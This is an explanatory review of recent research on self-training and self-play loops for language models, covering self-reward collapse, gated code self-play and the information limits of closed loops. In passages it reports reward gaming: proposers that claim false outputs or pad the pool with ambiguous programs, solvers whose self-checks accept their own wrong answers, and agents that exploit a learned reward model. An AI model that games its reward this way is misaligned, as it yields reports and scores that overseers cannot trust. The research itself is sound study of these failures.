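A small training set suits test-time training, in which a model practises on the questions it has to answer. Training on majority votes for 40 competition problems, with no answer key, improved scores on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. The researchers then chose 32 problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. Training still raised scores on both competitions, even though no vote on the training problems was correct after 100 steps, so the gain can't have come from learning the right answers to those 32.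 Earlier work that He and colleagues cite attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to better answer formatting, which a model could also learn from wrong votes.

They also measure when collapse occurs, using the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards match those an answer key would give. In the example with the wrong majority, one reward in eight still matched. When the match rate is below 1%, nearly every question must have a single wrong answer that the policy gives nearly every time.

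Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The time to collapse predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the ordinary training runs. Seven models is a small sample, however, and the measure isn't entirely label-free, contrary to the paper's claim. Although the vote needs no labels, the paper defines collapse by comparing each reward with the true answer.

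### Rewarding a hint that changes the answer

Neither voting on exact answers nor a verifier works when the task is to write a story or give advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, propose a reward for such tasks that uses only the model's own probabilities. A proposer writes a request q together with a hint h, such as advice to open a resignation letter with thanks for specific experiences. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that answer, a, would have been with the hint:

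δ = (1/T) × Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

If δ is 0.05, the hint makes each token of the original answer about 5% less likely on average. The researchers reason that δ is large only if the request is hard and the hint adds something the solver lacked. The proposer therefore earns δ, minus penalties for hints over 200 characters and for requests that resemble others in the batch.

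The solver then answers each request with and without the hint. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted one less likely, even when the prompt contains no hint. Although the proposer has learned to maximise δ, the system trains on only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Huang and colleagues explain that very large shifts can destabilise training, and that a hint that causes one may reveal the answer.

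The weakness is that δ measures change rather than improvement. A hint to reply in French would make an English answer extremely unlikely and earn the proposer a large reward, though the French answer might be no better. The filter probably removes such an extreme hint, but a mildly misleading one could pass. The paper includes a proof that the solver approaches the best available policy, but the proof assumes, among other things, that wrong preferences cause only limited error. It therefore assumes that hinted answers are mostly better, which is the main claim that needs to be shown.

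These are the average results after two rounds, for chat, instruction following and competition mathematics:

| Starting model and training | Chat | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, none | 8.9 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| R-Zero | 8.0 | 48.0 | 14.1 |
| G-Zero | 8.5 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 24.1 | 67.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero | 21.7 | 64.8 | 2.7 |
| G-Zero | 27.9 | 68.0 | 3.7 |

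G-Zero's performance fell less than R-Zero's outside mathematics, but it clearly improved in chat only for the Llama model. Less than a fifth of G-Zero's training pairs concerned mathematics or code. Huang and colleagues take the mathematics gain as evidence that careful structure learned from writing and advice carries over to calculation, though they didn't test this by removing the mathematical pairs.

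G-Zero has no judge, so its preferences depend on the model's existing ability to use advice well. People influence that advice through the proposer's prompt, which lists suitable kinds of task and includes two finished examples with hints.

### Training the judge along with the solver

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does use a judge, a separate reward model that scores every answer. As in Language Self-Play, the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's scores are low. A frozen judge can teach the solver only distinctions the judge can already make, so J-Zero also trains the judge in every iteration.

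If the judge labelled its own training pairs, it could reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero instead orders each pair by how the system produced the answers. In the first kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the second, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct one. The judge J then minimises:

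loss = −log σ(J(better answer) − J(worse answer))

Here σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the judge scores the supposedly better answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if the judge scores it one point lower.

The ordering doesn't use the judge's scores directly, but it still depends on them indirectly, because the solver became better than the proposer by training on those scores. To test the labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first iteration, it agreed with 87.9% of the role-based labels and 21.1% of the split-task labels. The system uses equal numbers of both, so about 55% of all labels were right by this measure, little better than chance. Agreement on the split-task labels passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement on the role-based labels fell to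 about 66%.

The researchers ran J-Zero for ten iterations with Qwen3-4B-Base and reran the two earlier systems for comparison, reporting each at its best point:

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two iterations, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge improved at a similar rate for three iterations and then levelled off. J-Zero's judge also improved on an independent test of reward models. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more polished style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

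J-Zero's title includes "zero data", but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers curated preference data with both human and AI help. With this judge frozen, J-Zero still achieves 82% of its gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. It therefore relies mainly on preferences from outside the loop, though training the judge adds a smaller, useful part of the gain. The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. Ten iterations amount to only 150 training steps for the solver, so the result doesn't show that a trained judge prevents a later decline.

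### Knowing when to stop

Self-reward is appealing partly because labels are expensive, and He and colleagues point out that reliable ones become harder to obtain as models approach or pass human expertise in a field. The early gains are also real, since they appear on exams written by people and can match the gains from training with correct answers. Voting may be enough for a short training run or for practice on a few dozen questions.

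However, an intrinsic reward doesn't show when it has stopped helping. Agreement and confidence keep rising while accuracy falls, so a developer who watches only the reward will see what looks like steady progress. Detecting the fall in accuracy requires an outside measure, such as a set of questions with known answers. This takes far fewer labels than labelling every training question, but people still decide when training has gone far enough. In the J-Zero comparison, for example, Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its average benchmark score began to fall and reported the model from just before the decline.

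### Checking one's own work

A model can also judge its own answer by checking it. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 25 + 7 × 3. Finding it may require trying many of the 192 combinations of order, operators and brackets, while checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. The model first writes an expression, then responds to a second prompt by checking whether the expression uses each number once and equals the target. The result of this check becomes the reward.

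On 4,000 training puzzles, this worked much better than a confidence reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Around step 200, the checker's verdicts became less accurate as the policy found expressions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The researchers interpret this as resistance to exploitation, but the recovery doesn't prove that the checking improved, because even a checker that accepts almost everything becomes more accurate as the solver improves.

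The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, but a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both. That version's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues class this reward as external because arithmetic, not the model's confidence, determines whether a verdict is right. The reward still fails the independence test because the model does the arithmetic itself, and each update can change how it does that arithmetic. For Countdown, checking the answers with a few lines of Python would remove this weakness. Self-verification would be more valuable for tasks that no short program can check, but the model's own check is also harder to test on those tasks.

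## What happens when the outside check is removed?

In self-play on programs, a Python interpreter can act as an outside check by supplying the reference answers used to compute rewards or by filtering which generated tasks enter training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) switched these two uses on and off separately to find out which keeps training stable.

### Seven combinations of gate and reward

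The system follows Absolute Zero's design, with one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and claims an output. The solver then predicts the output. The admission gate allows a task into the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, every proposal in a readable format enters the pool.

Each role can have a grounded reward, which uses the interpreter, or an intrinsic one, which doesn't. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the fraction of the 16 that match it, so an answer that appears ten times earns 10/16. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. For a grounded proposer, success means matching the interpreter's output, and for an intrinsic one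 it means matching the output that the proposer claimed. An intrinsic proposer can therefore earn the maximum by claiming a false output.

Python programs can behave differently from run to run, and the model saw a great deal of Python in pretraining. To exclude both influences, the researchers repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operators and two integer variables. In this language, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) returns 2 when x is 3 and y is −1, and every valid expression has exactly one output. The accuracies after training were:

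| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
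| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all four runs without the gate ended far below the untrained model. With the gate, even a solver that never received a true output rose from 0.14 to 0.67, only 0.04 below the fully grounded run. The gate had the same effect on tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code.

In the artificial language, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, so the claim that no reward suffices without a gate holds only for the Python task. The gains with the gate are also less certain than on the Python task, because they were only 0.07 to 0.10 and each accuracy, measured on 150 expressions, has a standard error of about 0.04.

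### Wrong agreement and ambiguous tasks

The two languages help to separate two routes to collapse. Solvers with an intrinsic reward collapsed in both languages, because that reward favors agreement among a solver's answers whether or not they are correct. The duplicate-removing program from earlier crashes on [5, 5, 5], so the task has no right answer, but with the gate off it still enters the pool. If nine of the solver's 16 answers are 5, four are 3 and three are 0, each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it, or 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19 respectively, and the update makes 5 more likely. Once all 16 answers are 5, nothing in the reward pushes the solver away from that answer.

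The solver uses the same weights on valid tasks, so a habit of giving answers that agree can spread to them. Pu and colleagues measure the damage by subtracting true accuracy from average agreement. In both ungated Python runs with an intrinsic solver, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost never right. Because agreement is easier to reach on corrupted tasks, Pu and colleagues found that these tasks earned more reward than clean ones.

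Solvers with a grounded reward collapsed only on Python, where some programs have no fixed output. For example, a program might put the words "ash" and "elm" in a set and return them as a list. Python can order the words differently each time it starts, so a solver that understands the program perfectly may still give a different order from the one the interpreter recorded. Without the gate, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose outputs depended on the order of sets, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. The proposer's reward rises whenever the solver fails, which encourages such programs. The solver's reward therefore became close to random, even though it was based on the interpreter's real outputs.

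### When the proposer knows the right outputs

With an intrinsic solver and no gate, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer had access to true outputs than when it did not. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and Pu and colleagues call it the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and a solver comes to agree with itself fastest on those.

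The reward formula suggests a simpler explanation, since a grounded proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver always gets wrong. If the solver is trained on agreement, these include tasks where its attempts already agree on a wrong answer, and further training on them reinforces that answer. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from two runs that differed in speed but ended at nearly the same accuracy, 0.002 and 0.007. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the grounded proposer did less harm there, judging by final accuracy.

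### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed tasks through the gate, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. When 5% got through, accuracy on the Python task fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

These percentages are the share of invalid proposals that pass the gate, not the share of admitted tasks that are invalid. If half of all proposals are invalid, a 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid, and if nine in ten are, it makes 78% of them invalid. The leak rate at which training collapses therefore depends on how often the proposer writes bad programs. Part of the early rise in the gap may also come from how invalid tasks are scored. With nine in ten proposals invalid, even a 5% leak would make 31% of the admitted tasks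 invalid. If those tasks count as answered wrongly, any agreement on them widens the gap, even if the solver is as good as before on valid tasks.

On a broader test that included other kinds of task, a 40% leak eliminated about 95% of the gain the model made with a strict gate. The model scored 0.619 with the strict gate and 0.329 with the 40% leak, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. Pu and colleagues describe the score as holding up until the leak reached 70%, which gives a misleading impression of robustness.

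Earlier theory would have predicted that training could tolerate more leakage. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, on a fixed set of tasks, learning from a noisy verifier becomes harmful only when the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. The leaking gate was always more likely to admit a valid task than a failed one, yet training still collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because bad tasks in the pool also change what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, though, since the proof concerns errors in judging answers and the leak concerns errors in admitting tasks.

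The researchers also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. At step 500, this run's accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. They conclude that loosening the gate does harm even after training has settled. Yet a run with a 5% leak from the first step finished at 0.668, although it had admitted bad tasks for longer. Results may vary a lot between repeated runs, and the paper doesn't report that variation.

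### What the stable runs still had

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more than how the system scores it, and that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward. This fits their Python results well as a claim about where to put an interpreter, but it doesn't show that self-play can do without an outside check. In the stable run with two intrinsic rewards, Python still executed every proposed program twice and rejected those that crashed or gave different outputs. Only one of the seven combinations left the interpreter out of both the gate and the rewards, and it collapsed in both languages.

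The gate checked only whether each task had a stable output, and never gave the solver that output. The likely reason accuracy still rose is that wrong predictions for a well-defined program tend to differ from one another. The right output can therefore be the most common answer even when the solver seldom gives it, and sharpening toward the most common answer then raises accuracy. Some of the rise from 0.14 may also come from better formatting.

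If this is the reason, the gate only delays the problem with intrinsic rewards. He and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on mathematics problems that a validity gate would presumably have admitted, and even their longest-lasting run collapsed after about 68,000 prompts. Each run in *Survive or Collapse* used at most 5,600 solver prompts (700 steps of eight prompts). The runs also used only one 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and two versions of one kind of task, predicting an output. It remains unknown whether the gate would keep working over a longer run, or for tasks that an interpreter can't test for validity.

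A stable run could also stop improving. The fully grounded run with the gate learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 while it reused stored tasks, and then stagnated. In the run with intrinsic rewards and a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of new problems at a suitable difficulty, since letting in more failed tasks raised the share that entered only after training had collapsed.

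### Who operates the gate

Pu and colleagues varied how strict the gate was but not what did the checking. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, whose test of fresh data came up earlier, varies the checker in a simpler kind of training. In each round, a code model writes programs, a filter selects 5,000 of them, and the model is trained to imitate the selection. The filter is either a fixed check, such as whether the program compiles, or the model's own judgment of its programs.

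If p is the probability that the model writes program c for prompt x, and r is the probability that the filter accepts it, the next round imitates the distribution:

q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) ÷ Z(x)

Z rescales the total to 1. If 60% of the model's programs are sound, a fixed check that accepts all of them and a quarter of the faulty ones raises the sound share to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. A reviewer that accepts 90% of sound and faulty programs alike leaves the share at 60%, the same as no review. The paper proves that self-review turns into unfiltered training once the model accepts whatever it tends to write.

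In the clearest experimental case, a model gave each of its own programs a yes-or-no score. Its acceptance scores rose over the rounds while its results on programming benchmarks fell. A judge that changes along with the model writing the programs can start to accept that model's faults, whereas a compiler can't because it doesn't change with the model.

The fixed filters didn't prevent a decline either, although an outside gate was enough to prevent one during 700 steps of self-play. The training methods may explain the difference. Imitation copies every accepted program, including its style and undetected faults, whereas GRPO stops changing the policy on a task once all its answers earn the same reward. The model may also matter, since most of these experiments used SantaCoder, an older model with 1.1 billion weights. But three newer model families declined too when no filter was in place.

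### A language model trained on its own text

Ordinary text cannot be checked by running it through an interpreter, as code can. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, examined what happens when a capable language model keeps training on its own unchecked text. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 1 billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the original training text.

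The researchers measured the average score on six benchmarks and perplexity on the original training text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model and prompt | Benchmarks: start → round 1 → round 3 | Perplexity: start → round 1 → round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, empty | 59.9 → 59.5 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.34 → 11.84 |
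| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 → 59.2 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.64 → 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.8 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 11.50 → 12.01 |
| 13B, empty | 65.3 → 64.5 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 9.32 → 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 → 64.6 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 9.64 → 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 → 64.0 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 9.63 → 10.12 |

After three rounds, every version was worse on both measures, but the benchmark averages had fallen by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, a much slower decline than the fall to near zero in ungated self-play. The larger model's perplexity did improve in the first round with an empty prompt.

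Filtering didn't turn the decline into a gain. The 7-billion-weight model wrote three times as much text as needed, ranked it by its own perplexity, and trained on one third of it:

| Text kept for one round | Benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Highest perplexity | 59.5 | 11.40 |

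Keeping the middle third preserved the benchmark average, but perplexity rose more than it did without a filter. This filter measures only the model's own confidence, so the result doesn't show what an outside check, such as a fact-checker or an interpreter, would have achieved.

A control run suggests that the generated text, not the extra training, lowered the scores. Training on one billion tokens from the collection used in OLMo-2's second stage of pretraining raised the smaller model's benchmark average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3. Poor quality seems a more likely main cause than lack of variety. The researchers found no consistent relation between the diversity of the generated text and the scores. But when GPT-4o compared text that the smaller model had written from an empty prompt with original text, it preferred the generated text in 10.8% of cases in the first round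 and 1.4% in the third.

Nakamura and colleagues infer that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because it includes no such pipeline. It shows that generating and imitating text, with no check on which text is right, made two fairly capable models slightly worse.

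### Model collapse and the original data

The best-known result of this kind comes from an older paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It defines model collapse as the gradual loss of the original distribution when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare things disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare bird, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it, and a model that copies that sample exactly will never mention the bird again. In this idealised setting, repeated sampling ends with a model that gives only one output.

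Their language experiment used Wikipedia articles and OPT-125m, a model with 125 million weights. Each new generation trained on the previous one's continuations of the articles, and perplexity on the real articles rose. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor. That version also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact. They generated the text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones even before any retraining.

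Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied to the 2023 preprint of this work before the journal version came out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they pointed out that most such experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Test error rose over the rounds when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

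A simple mathematical case shows why. Suppose each round fits a straight-line model with d inputs to T data points whose noise has variance σ², and generates the next round's data from the fit. The expected error after n rounds is:

replacing: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Round n contributes only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. A third arrangement uses equally large datasets but fills each one entirely from the latest model, and its error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. As multiples of the first round's error, this gives:

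| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data therefore slows the decline, but the error stays bounded only when the old data are kept. After 100 rounds, the original points make up 1% of the accumulated set, which is another case where a small share of outside data doesn't imply a bad outcome. The original data also don't have to come from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that kept the language models stable.

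Keeping the data prevents runaway decline, but that doesn't mean the model improves. In the formula, the error after many rounds is still 64% higher than after the first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error in image models also rose slowly when data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulating large amounts of generated data left the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

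The speed of collapse in published experiments may also depend on how the software sets its random seed. The seed is the number a program starts from when it picks tokens at random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random choices. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-weight model on its own text for three generations. When every request in every generation used the same seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15, because the repeated random choices favored the same words each time and training made those words even more likely. When all requests used one seed that changed each generation, the share ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every request it stayed above 0.99. Even with separate seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent within three generations, while their scores for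 variety remained high.

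## Can a closed loop keep improving?

Many of the training loops described so far eventually stopped improving or got worse, but these failures don't show that every closed loop must fail. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a loop that uses no signal about its target beyond its own weights can't gain information about that target.

### The data processing inequality

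The argument rests on a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. If a record is the only source of information about something, processing the record can't add to that information. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph.

Let Pₜ be the model's weights in round t and X the capability it should acquire. In each round, the model generates data Qₜ from its weights, and the training algorithm computes new weights from the old ones and the data:

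Qₜ = G(Pₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = T(Pₜ, Qₜ)

If neither step uses any other signal about X, the theorem gives:

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

Suppose X is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the world, both answers are equally likely at first, and the model's weights favour the right one with a probability of 0.9. The mutual information I between X and the weights is then about 0.53 bits. If the model wrote a thousand essays on the question and trained on all of them, the chance that it favours the right answer would still be at most 0.9, because every essay would derive from the same weights.

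This holds for any method of generating data and any training algorithm, provided that three assumptions are true:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The model generates data from its weights alone | Prompts that contain documents or search results |
| Training uses only the old weights and the generated data | An answer key, a laboratory result, or a developer who picks the best version by its exam score |
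| The random choices in both steps have nothing to do with X | Random numbers that come from measuring the thing in question |

The inequality limits information, which isn't the same as accuracy. In the earlier sharpening example, accuracy rose from 41% to 70% without any new information.

The inequality also tells us little when the target isn't uncertain. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so in information theory the answer carries zero bits. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero before and after training, even if training teaches the model to multiply.

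### Measuring when a loop repeats itself

The inequality sets a ceiling but doesn't predict when a loop will stop improving. For that, Wang and colleagues propose a measure they call *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small separate language model on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to measure how hard the next round's text is to predict:

Cₜ = ℓ(Dₜ) − ℓ(Dₜ₋₁)

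Dₜ is the data from round t, and ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model trained on Dₜ₋₁. If ℓ is 1.20 for the old text and 1.50 for the new text, the gain is 0.30. The researchers stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. If the first gain was 0.30, the threshold is 0.03.

If the small model fits the old data exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence of the new data from the old plus the change in entropy. If a model began to write random strings, both terms would rise. So despite its name, the measure detects novelty, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. A low value is more informative because it means the new round closely resembles the last.

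The researchers followed six self-training methods, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds each, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. In every case, accuracy on a mathematics test rose, levelled off and fell, and the gain dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. On average, the models scored 39.0% after the last round. Stopping by the gain would have given 46.3%, and stopping by accuracy on held-out questions, which requires an answer key, would have given 47.0%. Stopping by the gain would therefore have avoided most of the loss without an answer key.

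The simplest of the six loops had the steepest decline, from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. The theoretical argument doesn't explain this decline, because the loop scored its answers against the correct ones. That gave it an outside signal, so the inequality didn't apply. Repetition is a likelier cause. From the peak to the last round, the average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 75.4% to 55.6%.

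### What computation can add

Suppose a proposer multiplies two prime numbers, 8,009 and 9,001, and gives the solver only the product, 72,089,009, to factor. Creating the task takes one multiplication, and so does checking the answer, but a solver that tries the primes in order needs 1,008 divisions to find 8,009. Without outside input, the loop has created a task with a reliable answer that the solver can't easily find.

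In classical information theory, the product of two primes already determines its factors, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being shown the factors. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is the wrong observer to consider, because real learners have limited computing power. They mention the two-prime case only in passing, but they prove a related result for one-way permutations, which rearrange a set of strings and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a limited observer, predicting the input from the output leaves more uncertainty than predicting the output from the input, although classical theory gives the same total uncertainty for both.

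They divide the information in a dataset into two parts. *Time-bounded entropy* is what still looks random to a learner with a given amount of computing time. *Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is the structure that such a learner has to store in order to predict the rest as well as it can. Formally, for data D and a time limit T, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises:

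|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. If P* is the best program, then:

epiplexity: S_T(D) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(D) = E[log₂ 1/P*(D)]

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits long and only three programs run fast enough:

| Program | Length | Bits still needed for the data | Total |
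|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each bit as a coin toss | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Contains the main pattern | 240 | 500 | 740 |
| Also contains many exceptions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The second program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 240 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500 bits. A learner with more time might be able to run a fourth program that predicts the data better, which could change both numbers.

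By these definitions, computation can create information, but some of that information is useless to a learner. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 256-bit string into a million bits. The output's classical entropy is still at most 256 bits. For a learner without the secret, the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing to learn from it.

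Finzi and colleagues showed how much the outcome varies by comparing three simple programs of equal length and running time. Each is a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly and stored little structure. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not find a pattern in the result. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and stored much more structure.

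Whether a solver can learn from factoring problems depends on the size of the primes. With small primes, it can learn divisibility tests and a systematic way to search. With primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, so the solver would probably learn no more from practice than it did from rule 30. A proposer rewarded for making the solver fail could easily choose the larger primes.

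The direction of a task matters for real data too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the moves listed either before or after the final position. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. Putting the position first left more of the data unpredictable, but with enough computing power the models also learned more structure from it.

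The theory is less complete than the examples might suggest. The strongest general proof shows that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which the researchers concede is very modest. In practice, they usually estimate epiplexity by adding up how far a model's training loss lies above its final level, a convenient method that they say is not rigorous. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure in the data is useful for any particular task. AlphaZero is still the best evidence that computation can create a lot of useful structure. The game rules and training algorithm take little space to write down, but the trained networks hold megabytes of information about how to play.

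### Consequences and new facts

The two arguments are compatible. The inequality is true, and the reply concerns what a limited learner can do with information it already has. Together they imply that a closed loop may get better at working out what follows from its starting point, but can't learn any other facts about the world.

What a model can learn in a closed loop depends on what follows from the material already in it. Suppose a model has learned that a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. With practice at such sums, it can work out that the train should arrive at 11:05, even if no text ever stated this. But no amount of practice will reveal whether yesterday's train was late, because that doesn't follow from what the model has learned. Both questions are about the world, so the limit doesn't simply separate mathematics from everything else.

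A loop also needs a reliable way to work out what follows from a task's premises. For instance, if most of a model's answers give an arrival time of 10:65, a majority vote would reinforce the mistake, while calculating the time in Python would correct it.

Whether the interpreter counts as an outside signal depends on what P includes. If P is only the weights, the interpreter violates the second assumption, and the weights can gain information from it. If P is the whole system, including the interpreter, the total information can't grow, but more of it can move into the weights.

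### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul draws the boundary around the whole system and argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

Feedback must be informative enough to learn from and stay aligned with the outside observer's judgement. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback itself, so a flaw in the reward remains however long training lasts. Coverage means that the agent's experience must include everything the observer cares about, since rewarding the right behaviour doesn't help if the agent never tries it. The third condition, scale, means having enough memory and computing power. Schaul sets it aside when he considers what is possible in principle, because he expects computing power to keep growing.

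His example of a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how the conditions work together. The agent learns to break theorems into simpler ones and to state intermediate results that it can reuse. It proves a growing share of the statements in its collection until it can eventually prove the hypothesis. Lean's feedback is reliable but doesn't indicate which results lead towards the hypothesis, so the agent depends on coverage to reach the right area of mathematics and on scale to get there in a reasonable time. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because any proof the agent finds already follows from the axioms.

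Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. He finds no current training method sufficient for an agent that works with language in general. Next-token prediction relies on real text, but it matches what users want only loosely and can't go beyond that text. Human preferences match what people want but have to come from outside the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can run inside a closed system, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

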